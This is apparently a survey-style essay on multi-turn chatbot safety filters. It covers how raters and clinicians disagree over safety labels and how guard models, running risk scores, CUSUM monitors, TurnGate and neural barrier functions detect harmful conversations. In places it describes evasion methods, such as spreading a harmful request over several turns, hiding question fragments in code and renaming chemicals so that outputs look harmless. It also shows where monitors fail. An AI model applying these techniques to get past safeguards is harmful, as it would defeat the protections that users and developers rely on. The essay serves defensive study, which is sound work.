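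Cut-offs can matter as much as the choice of scheme. In Cao and colleagues' results, the tested models' average scores range from about 6.6 to 8.3, on either side of the cut-off of 7, so moving the cut-off by a point could change the attack success rates considerably. Five human experts checked 100 of the conversations and agreed with the judge model more than 80 per cent of the time. The tested models answered within prepared conversations whose earlier replies came from other chatbots, so the scores cover some histories that the tested model might never have produced itself.

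### What large panels disagree about

Most datasets use three to five raters per conversation, too few to distinguish an unusual rater from a divided public. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited far larger panels for *DICES Dataset*. In the part they analyse most closely, 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity, each rated the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 raters for careless work. A reply counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions, which covered political bias and brand promotion as well as dangerous content.

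Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". The label from the company's own safety experts differed from the panel's majority in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and in 4 per cent only the majority did. A failure set based on the majority would thus have been much smaller than one based on the experts. (The researchers had selected conversations in which people were trying to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary conversations would probably divide raters less.)

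Larger panels make labels more consistent, but they don't remove the underlying disagreement. If 40 per cent of the public would call a reply unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will produce an "unsafe" majority about 35 per cent of the time, so the label depends largely on who is chosen. With a hundred raters, the majority will almost always call the reply safe, but 40 per cent of the public would still disagree.

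Aroyo and colleagues could not separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to do so using the same ratings. They listed simple features of each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject" or "the user asks for advice". For each rater, a program then searched for rules that predicted an "unsafe" rating from combinations of these features. They compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels, which showed where the rater had departed from the experts.

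Some raters misunderstood the task and marked replies as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful. In effect, they applied something close to SafeMTData's scheme when the instructions called for SafeDialBench's. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without contradicting a harmful claim, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe.

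A follow-up question may do no harm itself, but it invites the user to continue. The raters who objected to such questions may have been judging whether the conversation was still in the *safe set*, while the experts judged whether it had entered the *failure set*. Both groups could be right. The instructions would have to state which set the raters should judge, because a barrier trained on a mixture of both judgements has no clear meaning.

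Oesterling and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each source of disagreement: better training for misunderstandings, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation where people hold different values. They also found that ratings differed between groups. In one example, a chatbot responded to a user who believed in a flat Earth by talking warmly about nature and mentioning Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. However, according to earlier work reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographic categories do.

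Replacing human raters with language models doesn't settle what is unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of them. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement among three models that rated prompts derived from DICES (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), and the ratings varied little with demographic context. The researchers regard this as a sign of robustness. But people disagree about this material, so the models may agree because they share one group's view.

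### Clinicians rating the same replies

Even experts disagree about which chatbot replies are desirable, including where lives are at stake. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 replies concerning severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71 and 77 per cent of the time.

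How good 74 per cent agreement is depends on how often the raters would have agreed by chance. If two clinicians each approve half of all replies at random, they will agree 50 per cent of the time, so 74 per cent is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each approves 80 per cent at random, they will agree 68 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent is less than a fifth of the way. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts gave the same verdict on 78 to 87 per cent of 100 counselling dialogues, but after correction for chance their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

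Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found still weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight factors. They shared instructions and a calibrated rubric, but reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically regard as the minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists' ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random carelessness would not produce.

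In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the person talking first, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. An average of their scores matches none of these approaches, so a model trained on it may learn to behave in a way that no clinician would recommend.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a task that sounds harder. Six clinicians rated 90 complete conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three rating each one. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, and they were unanimous on 75 per cent of ratings. A language model using the same rubric reached an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus.

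The rubric probably explains part of the difference. Its 30 items concern specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk. *VERA-MH* (2026), a follow-up on the same rubric, attributes improved agreement to narrower questions and a fixed order of decisions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters reached substantial agreement on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis after clinicians helped write the criteria.

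But all of Bentley and colleagues' raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. The study shows that a trained team can apply one rule consistently, which a classifier's labels require, but not that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists would accept the rule.

### From the user's intent to the assistant's output

Developers can also change what the label refers to. Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, although the details would have been equally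 useful to a bomber.

Their alternative is to judge the reply. For illicit activities, the new policy asks raters to decide whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". During training, each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. The reward is 0.1 for a bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1, and might be 0.6 for a refusal that offers useful alternatives. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained this way gave safer replies to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests. A language model graded the replies, so these results also depend on a judge.

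The change removes some responses from the failure set and adds others. A general overview of how car thieves work can now be acceptable even if the question resembles a request for advice. An innocent-sounding question no longer keeps detailed instructions for a dangerous procedure from counting as a failure. Filtering depends less on inferring the user's motives, so the filter's state can be smaller.

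Judging outputs still requires some memory. Under Yuan and colleagues' policy, if a user has said that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that would otherwise be allowed. The state must therefore record whether the user has revealed a harmful purpose, which people can do in countless ways. The impostor, for example, never announces an intention to steal, but mentions that Maria will soon want her phone back. Judging outputs makes Rule A no harder, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of Rule B, because the same transfer is harmless for one caller and harmful for another.

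### Harms that no single turn carries

Some harms occur without any single turn that a rater could label unsafe. OpenAI's 2025 categories include emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or their own well-being. They also include replies that affirm delusional beliefs. A warm reply to a lonely person is harmless by itself, but many such replies can encourage reliance. If each of 200 such replies scores 8 out of 10, Cao and colleagues' lowest-score rule gives the whole conversation an 8.

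A label for this kind of harm has to apply to a longer history, and the state needs something like a running count. Any limit on that count would be arbitrary, because people become dependent or deluded at different rates.

Human raters rarely see enough to judge whether a conversation is unsafe. The DICES conversations have at most five turns, and Bentley and colleagues limited theirs to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences of mental-health advice can take months or years to appear. Examples are also scarce. OpenAI estimated that 0.03 per cent of messages show signs of heightened attachment and 0.01 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about three of the first kind and one of the second. OpenAI therefore tests its models on conversations selected for their difficulty.

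OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one attempt to extend the state abstraction beyond a single conversation. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes short factual notes, called *safety summaries*, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In tests where the risk emerged across several conversations, OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a note could affect several later conversations.

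The summaries cover acute danger, not slowly growing dependence. Refusal is also a poor fallback for dependence and delusion, which is a good reason to build filters that predict where a conversation is heading. Jafari and colleagues warn that a generic disclaimer can feel dismissive to a distressed user and may worsen symptoms. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the chatbot contradicts the belief but continues the conversation and suggests people who could help.

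### One safe set, several, or none

Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve disagreement among experts instead of averaging it away. For safety filters, their findings suggest that some conversations have no single safe set, because each psychiatrist's ratings define a different failure set with its own safe set.

A control engineer might handle this disagreement with a larger margin, just as a car can brake earlier if nobody knows exactly where a wall is. For example, a designer could count a reply as a failure once 20 per cent of raters object to it. This works well if raters differ only in strictness, so that the strictest rater's objections include everyone else's. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. Each added rule can only make a reply more unsafe, because the researchers assume that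 harm comes from what a text contains, not from what it lacks.

That assumption fails when raters object to opposite things. Suppose a user hints at suicide. One clinician considers any reply without a crisis number a failure, and another considers giving the number immediately a failure because the user may stop talking. Each clinician would accept some reply, so the conversation is in both of their safe sets. But every reply either includes a crisis number or doesn't, so a cautious designer who combines their objections leaves the filter no acceptable reply. The joint safe set is therefore smaller than the overlap of the individual ones, which includes this conversation.

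Voting can fail in the same way. If a third clinician rejects both replies because they think a human should have taken over earlier, a majority objects both to including the referral and to leaving it out, even though two of the three clinicians each think one of the replies is fine.

A separate set for each deployer avoids these contradictions, because one organisation can choose one approach and train its raters to follow it. Bentley and colleagues' results suggest that the labels can then be consistent enough to learn from. This suits the bank, whose raters can check Rule A almost mechanically. If they disagree about whether the caller in turn 5 is an impostor or a husband with permission, the bank can rule that only the account holder may order a transfer.

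Letting the operator choose the rubric suits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because people in a crisis have usually had no say in that choice and may not know that clinicians disagree about it. Clearer questions and better training for raters would remove much of the disagreement in these studies, but probably not the conflict over how to answer someone who may be suicidal. In those conversations, a filter can at most keep the assistant's behaviour acceptable to the people whose ratings were used to train the filter.

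## Detection studies: classifier scores as the state of a conversation

Once people have labelled enough conversations, a developer can use them to train a *guard model*, a classifier that reads part or all of a conversation and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be unsafe. This is the simplest state abstraction in use. It maps every history to one number, and the proposed safe set contains every history that scores below a threshold.

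A classifier's score is most reliable on text that resembles its training examples. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared many guard models on three collections of user prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (100 is perfect). The paper's own guard, trained on WildGuardMix, scored 88.9 on new prompts from that collection but 69.3 on prompts from ToxicChat. A version trained on ToxicChat lost ten points when tested on WildGuardMix.

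### One message at a time

Many guard models score each message separately and raise an alarm if any score is above a threshold. Attackers get around this by spreading a harmful request over several turns. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites human testers whose multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that let through fewer than one in ten single-message attacks. Averaging the scores of all the messages doesn't help either, because one message with a score of 0.95 among nineteen with 0.05 gives an average of less than 0.1.

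Repeated testing also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless turns, and its errors are independent of one another. The probability of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 30 turns is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

To keep the rate at 1 per cent for the whole conversation, the guard could afford only one false alarm in about 3,000 turns.

Errors are rarely independent, though, because conversations tend to stay on one subject. Suppose each conversation has 30 turns and the guard wrongly flags 1 per cent of all turns. If the false alarms fill every turn of one conversation in a hundred, they affect 1 per cent of conversations. If no conversation has more than one false alarm, they affect 30 per cent. In a more realistic case, one conversation in ten is about medication, and the guard wrongly flags 10 per cent of the turns in those conversations and none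 elsewhere. Only 9.6 per cent of all conversations then have a false alarm, but these include 96 per cent of the conversations about medication, so the guard would be almost useless to a nurse.

Dependence between a guard's errors also makes attacks harder to catch. If its errors were independent, a guard that detects half of all harmful messages would catch at least one message in 97 per cent of attacks containing five such messages. If it always misses a particular attacker's phrasing, it will miss all five.

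*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five guards of this type on conversations that averaged about five turns. The guards wrongly flagged 15 to 22 per cent of the harmless conversations, which corresponds to 3 to 5 per cent per turn if the errors were independent. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. On average, each guard raised the alarm only after the chatbot's first harmful reply.

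### The whole conversation in view

A guard can instead judge the newest exchange with the rest of the conversation in view. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around it. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful question through a long piece of code and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with words such as "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless when read without the input.

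Their replacement is an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply as the model writes it and reads it together with what came before. On its own, it used 50 per cent more computation than the older design. They then put a small classifier in front, which passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. It passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system combines its score with the larger classifier's.

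Anthropic paid testers to break each version. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
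|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The original system had a published refusal rate of 0.38 per cent. If each request is one turn and errors are independent, it would refuse at least once in 11 per cent of 30-turn conversations, and the final version would do so in 1.5 per cent.

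The final version clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the final version were as vulnerable as the one above it in the table, the expected number would have been 1.7, with about an even chance of finding one or none. All these figures also concern a narrow set of weapons-related subjects, on which raters can probably agree more easily than on replies to someone in distress.

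Each label used to train the probe covers a whole exchange, so ordinary training would raise the score even for the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when harm appears. This score approximates the current margin g, not the safety value function V. Approximating g is enough where refusing is always possible and harmless.

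### A running risk score

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes time, so some designers carry a short summary of the risk forward. The most fully worked-out version is the Conversational Risk Accumulation framework in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. After each turn, it computes three signals:

- *Semantic drift* (S₁) measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request. A program converts the request and a summary of the present conversation into embeddings. S₁ is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero if they point in the same direction.
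- *Accumulated disclosures* (S₂) measures how much the assistant has revealed about particular people, organisations and places. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones.
- *Softening refusals* (S₃) is the downward slope of the assistant's refusals over a window of recent turns, six by default. It is positive if the assistant has begun to refuse less often.

S₂ grows faster as a profile nears completion. For each entity, the program multiplies the total weight of the disclosed facts by the square of the share of facts disclosed, then divides by the largest possible total. Suppose a customer's file contains a name (weight 0.05), an address (0.10), a balance (0.20) and an account number (0.35), for a total of 0.70. Revealing the name and address gives 0.15 × (1/2)² / 0.70, or about 0.05. Revealing the balance too gives 0.35 × (3/4)² / 0.70, or about 0.28,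 and adding the account number brings S₂ to 1.

The framework rescales S₁ and S₃ to lie between 0 and 1 and updates the risk after turn t as

risk(t) = 0.35 S₁(t) + 0.45 S₂(t) + 0.20 S₃(t)

By default, it issues a warning when the risk reaches 0.45. Operators can change the weights and the threshold.

This formula performed badly. The framework's main test set contains 1,200 generated conversations of eight user turns each, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. The usual measure for such tests is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. The formula reached 0.598, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a threshold set to catch 90 per cent of attacks, it also flagged 67 per cent of harmless conversations.

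One cause was S₂. The attacks that collected personal information were about invented people, while their harmless counterparts were about historical figures such as Marie Curie. Conversations about Curie contain more names and places that the program recognises, so they usually scored as more dangerous than the attacks.

A learned version, CRA-Net, replaces the formula with a small neural network. It carries 128 numbers from turn to turn and updates them using the three signals and five other features, including the length of the reply and the turn number. Its AUROC was 0.993, but it had partly memorised the wording of the test set. When a language model paraphrased the templates behind the conversations, the AUROC fell to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased sets. Both versions were trained with each conversation's final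 label copied to all its turns, with more weight on later turns, so the early scores partly reflect later events.

The framework's *time-to-detection* figure is the number of turns left in the conversation when the score first crosses the threshold, so a higher number means an earlier alarm. (One passage instead defines it as the number of turns until the attack's labelled starting point.) CRA-Net averaged 1.83 turns and the variant 3.65, but the variant wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the harmless conversations, compared with 0.8 per cent for CRA-Net. Because the figure is measured from the end of the conversation, it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful reply.

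Tests on other data show that the boundary is unstable. On a set of 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, CRA-Net ranked conversations well (0.919), but with the threshold from its original test set it caught only 21 per cent of the attacks. On a larger test set with five types of attack, the variant's threshold was 0.476, and at that level it flagged every ordinary chat in a comparison sample. At a threshold of 0.492 it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the test set. But the new threshold was chosen using those same ordinary chats, and it is only 0.016 above the old one, so a small shift in scores for users who write differently could bring back the false alarms.

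CRA-Net also failed on some types of attack that it hadn't seen in training. When the developers left attacks that collected personal information out of the training data, it gave every one of them a lower score than every harmless counterpart, an AUROC of zero. When it was trained on four types of attack and tested on a fifth, its average AUROC was 0.628.

Guards that reread the full transcript did better. GPT-4o-mini ranked the main test set perfectly, and Qwen3Guard, a small open guard model, reached 0.997 on the attacks written by people. The main argument for a running score is speed, and even that is uncertain. CRA-Net itself needs 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its signals took 73 milliseconds per turn. Another guard, Llama Guard 3, read a whole transcript in 84 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard needed about a second.

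Memory may also add little when an attack is visible early. *HRGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for attempts to manipulate personal relationships. It applies one threshold to the risk in each turn and another to a running total in which older risk gradually fades. Versions with only one of the two thresholds raised alarms much as the full version did, and for most of the models tested the alarms came mainly at turn 2.

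### How early should the alarm come?

Yan and colleagues designed SafeDream to raise the alarm before the model gives a harmful reply. At each turn, a network condenses the internal activations of a language model that has read the conversation so far into 69 numbers, and a second network turns these into a risk between 0 and 1. The system converts the risk to its log-odds Λ and adds it to a running total:

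G(t) = max { 0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ }

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The method, known as CUSUM, dates from 1954 and detects small but persistent changes. For example, suppose κ is −3, a risk of about 5 per cent, and the alarm sounds when G reaches 5. An attacker whose messages each carry a risk of 27 per cent (log-odds of −1) adds 2 to G per turn, so the alarm sounds on the third turn even though no message's risk exceeded 50 per cent. Since G can't fall below zero, an attacker can't use a long harmless opening to offset later harmful messages.

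If the total is close to the threshold, the system simulates sixteen three-turn continuations, eight with messages drawn from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attacks would raise the total much more than the harmless messages would, it triggers the alarm immediately.

On three collections of attacks, the alarm came on average between 1.06 and 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply. The system wrongly flagged between 6.6 and 8.0 per cent of harmless conversations. On the largest collection, removing the simulations cut the average lead from 1.11 turns to 0.53. Removing the running total instead raised the lead to 1.49 turns, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9 to 13.8 per cent. Even 7.9 per cent is high for conversations of about five turns. If each five-turn stretch of a harmless 30-turn conversation independently carried that risk, 39 per cent of such conversations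 would trigger an alarm.

The lead also depends heavily on what counts as the first harmful reply. Yan and colleagues used three classifiers and required two of them to agree. If one classifier is enough, the first harmful reply comes earlier, and the alarm comes 1.53 turns too late on average. Each classifier was given only the reply, not the rest of the conversation, so an attack whose replies all look innocent individually has no harmful reply by this definition.

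Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, concentrate on exactly those attacks. In *Defending Against Multi-Turn Distributed Intent*, a post introducing the work, they put the success rate of such attacks on leading commercial models above 96 per cent. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation together with the reply that the model is about to send, and either passes or blocks it. It should block at the *closure turn*, the first turn at which the information given would be enough for a capable person to achieve a harmful goal:

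t* = min { t : Suff(x(t), goal) = 1 }

Here x(t) is the history including the proposed reply, and Suff is 1 if the information suffices.

To train the monitor, TurnGate, they had an automated attacker question commercial models about chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker tried many lines of questioning and stopped once an evaluator judged the collected answers sufficient, which marked the closure turn. The dataset contains 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical vocabulary. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, first on the labelled turns and then by trial and error, with rewards for good timing. They report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors and refuses few harmless requests.

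The two projects value early alarms in opposite ways. Suppose that in turn 6 the information becomes sufficient and the first obviously harmful reply appears. Yan and colleagues would count an alarm in turn 4 as a lead of two turns. Shen and colleagues would count it as premature and reduce the monitor's reward, because the user might have been harmless and the answers in turns 4 and 5 would have done no damage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, recommends reporting another point, the earliest at which the harmful goal is identifiable.

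The better time to raise an alarm depends largely on what the monitor can see. SafeDream decides before the reply exists, so it has to predict what the model will reveal. TurnGate reads the reply before deciding. Shen and colleagues point out that the same questions can be harmless if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies working details. If a monitor can block the decisive reply, an earlier alarm helps only when the monitor would otherwise miss that reply. *THRD* (2026) describes a system that judges some replies only after sending them and uses the verdict in the next turn. Such a system needs an early warning because it can't take back the decisive reply.

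TurnGate closely resembles the safety filters of control engineering. The set of histories that don't yet contain sufficient information is invariant, because the monitor can block any reply that would take the conversation out of the set. The difficulty is that Suff depends on the user's goal, which is known during training but not in use. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask the same questions and receive the same answers, so a monitor that reads only the conversation can't judge both correctly.

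### What equal scores can hide

A score threshold can mark the boundary of a set of conversations, but whether that set is invariant also depends on what can happen next, which may differ between conversations with the same score. Suppose two conversations both score 0.4. In one, a user has asked about the history of explosives in alarming language but learned nothing useful. In the other, a user has calmly collected four of the five facts needed to make an explosive. A reply that supplies the fifth fact would give the second user everything they need, while the first user would still lack the other four facts.

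A running score doesn't avoid this problem. It is easy to update, because its next value depends only on its present value and the features of the new turn. But predicting the next value also requires knowing which features the next turn is likely to have, and those depend on parts of the history that the score leaves out. Yan and colleagues try to predict them with a lookahead. Unlike the safety value function, the lookahead averages over randomly chosen attack messages instead of taking the worst case, and it doesn't account for other replies the assistant could give.

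The study's tests suggest that a summary of a single turn isn't enough. A network that processed the 69 numbers for each turn separately could barely distinguish attacks from harmless conversations (an AUROC of 0.517), while one that processed them as a sequence reached 0.908. Shuffling the turns lowered the second network's AUROC to 0.633, though part of that drop may be because it was never trained on shuffled conversations.

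The more successful detectors in these studies avoid the problem by keeping the history. Exchange classifiers, TurnGate and the guards that read full transcripts take the conversation as input each time they run, so their state is the history, and the score is only an assessment of it. The safe set therefore has no explicit description. Li and colleagues note that defences of this kind run without a written definition of the violation they are meant to detect.

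At the bank, a guard that checks each message separately can't enforce Rule A. An exchange classifier can if its input includes the confirmation from the bank's system, although a single stored bit would be more reliable. The running risk score would probably fail to enforce Rule B, because the conversation drifts little from Maria's account, the assistant has made no refusals that could soften, and reading out the balance raises the score just as much when the caller is the real Maria. An exchange classifier trained on the bank's policy might detect the remark about the phone in turn 5 and block the transfer in turn 6. But a customer who wants to move her money before going into hospital herself could easily get the same score, and for her the transfer would be the right reply.

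## Attack experiments with sentence embeddings as the state

A single risk score carries too little information about what can happen next, and a full transcript is too long to compute a safe set on. Hu and colleagues' *neural barrier function*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026, instead condenses a conversation into 768 numbers, updates them with every message and learns a boundary between safe and unsafe values. It is the fullest attempt so far at a safe set for whole conversations, and the team tested it by running automated attacks on the chatbots it guards.

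### From messages to a barrier

An encoder first turns each message into an embedding of 768 numbers. The default encoder is a small public model. According to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as questions and their answers, to pick out each text's partner from a random batch. Related texts therefore tend to get similar embeddings.

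A neural network f then updates the *hidden state* x, another list of 768 numbers, which starts at zero. A second network, g, tries to predict the embedding of the chatbot's reply:

x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k))

z(k) ≈ g(x(k), u(k))

Here u(k) is the embedding of the user's message in turn k, and z(k) is the embedding of the reply. Training moves the predicted replies closer to the real ones, which tends to make x retain some information about the earlier messages.

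A third network reads the old state and the new message, and predicts how a judge model would score the coming reply on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as unsafe. The *safety predictor* h compares the probability of a 5 with the probability of the likeliest safe score:

h(x, u) = P(5) − max { P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4) }

The sign of h doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk. If a score of 5 has probability 0.30 and the safe scores have probabilities 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, h is 0.05 and the message counts as unsafe, although the reply has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If a 5 has probability 0.45 and a 4 has probability 0.50, h is −0.05 and the message counts as safe.

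The barrier function looks for the worst message that could plausibly come next:

φ(x) = max over plausible u of h(x, u) + η

The safe set contains the states where φ is negative. This sign convention is the reverse of the one for the car, where the barrier function was positive inside the safe set. The threshold η is zero or more, and raising it shrinks the safe set.

For training, Hu and colleagues collected 5,327 conversations in which automated attackers questioned GPT-3.5-turbo. The attackers succeeded in 2,254 of them. One part of the training penalises f and h if the updated state and the user's next message give a positive h. This penalty leaves out the last three turns of each conversation, when the attack may already be unstoppable. Nobody knows at which turn an attack becomes unstoppable, so Hu and colleagues chose the number that worked best in most of their tests.

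### What the state leaves out

The update from x(k−1) to x(k) uses only the user's message, so the chatbot's actual reply never enters the state. The code in AlphaNeural's *NBF-LLM*, a copy of the model's documentation, confirms this. Suppose a user asks the same four questions in two conversations, and the chatbot refuses the fourth in one but answers it in full in the other. Both conversations reach the same state, even if the full answer was a failure. This violates the status condition for a sound abstraction, and probably the transition condition too, since a chatbot that has already given half an answer may be more likely to give the rest.

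Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the same messages always produce consistent replies. This may be roughly true of one model with fixed settings. But they trained the networks on GPT-3.5-turbo and then used them to guard other models, so h always estimates how GPT-3.5-turbo would have replied. The filter may therefore block a message that the guarded model would have refused anyway.

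The design has practical advantages, though. The filter needs only the text of the user's messages, so unlike the barriers of Tran and colleagues, it works with models whose internal activations are inaccessible. It also stops a message before the guarded model does any computation on it. The filter and its encoder together have about 115 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in the models they guard.

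The encoder's developers intended it for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it cuts off any text after the first 384 word pieces (words or parts of words). If a customer pastes in a long letter and puts her question underneath, the question may be missing from the state.

Embeddings also tend to represent a text's subject better than its logic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that cosine similarity, the usual measure, mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a different encoder. Two almost identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

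The embedding may still contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in encoders that handle both text and images, adding "not" shifted a text's embedding by about 31 per cent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. Comparing similarities misses this shift, but a network could be trained to detect it. A developer in the forum thread *Sentence similarity models not capturing opposite sentences* reports that a retrained version of Hu and colleagues' default encoder handles negation much better. Hu and colleagues' safety predictor could in principle learn the same distinction, but only if the training data contain enough conversations in which a "not" changes the label.

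At the bank, this state can't support Rule A. The bank's system confirms the caller's code in turn 3, but the state includes only user messages, so it omits the confirmation. A correct code and a wrong one differ by a few digits and probably have very similar embeddings, so the filter would treat verified and unverified callers almost alike. The state works slightly better for Rule B, because the remark about Maria's phone in turn 5 comes from the caller and changes the state. A predictor trained on many conversations with impostors might learn to block such remarks. But the embedding would mostly reflect the subject, transferring money before someone returns from hospital, which honest customers also raise.

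### What the certificate covers

Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that they call an invariant safety certificate. It has two conditions, which must hold at every turn:

- φ(x(k−1)) < 0, so no plausible message can draw an unsafe reply in this turn.
- φ(f(x(k−1), u)) < 0 for every plausible message u, so the same will be true in the next turn whatever the user writes now.

If both conditions hold throughout, every reply is safe. The proof assumes that the learned networks are right. It treats a reply as safe whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability to a safe score than to a 5, and it treats f as the true rule by which conversations develop.

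Checking the conditions would require the maximum of h over every plausible message, which Hu and colleagues never compute. They define the plausible messages as those that known attack methods produce, and assume that the message an attacker actually sends is the worst one available, both for this turn and for the next. Under that assumption, the maximum is the value of h for the recorded message. But the attack programs that produced the training data had no access to h, so there is no reason to expect their messages to maximise it. Hu and colleagues list the method's reliance on known attack strategies as a limitation.

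The filter they deploy doesn't compute the maximum either. When a message arrives, it calculates h for that message and blocks it if

h(x(k−1), u(k)) + η ≥ 0

This rule and the theorem apply to different conversations. If the theorem's conditions hold, h + η is negative for every plausible message, so the filter blocks none of them. If the filter blocks one, φ wasn't negative and the conditions have failed.

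Hu and colleagues connect the two by considering only the messages that remain after filtering. h + η is negative by construction for those messages, so the guarantee amounts to the claim that h is accurate. The same is true for any filter that can always refuse.

The paper illustrates the filter with a six-turn conversation in which the attacker, who secretly wants instructions for a bank robbery, starts with harmless questions about films. The value of h is −0.5567 for the question about the appeal of heist films and −0.6227 for the one about famous examples and their plots. In turn 3 the attacker asks how the characters usually plan their heists, and h rises to −0.0010. It is −0.0011 in turn 4, about the characters' difficulties, and −0.2174 in turn 5, about their escape. The judge scored all five replies between 1 and 3.

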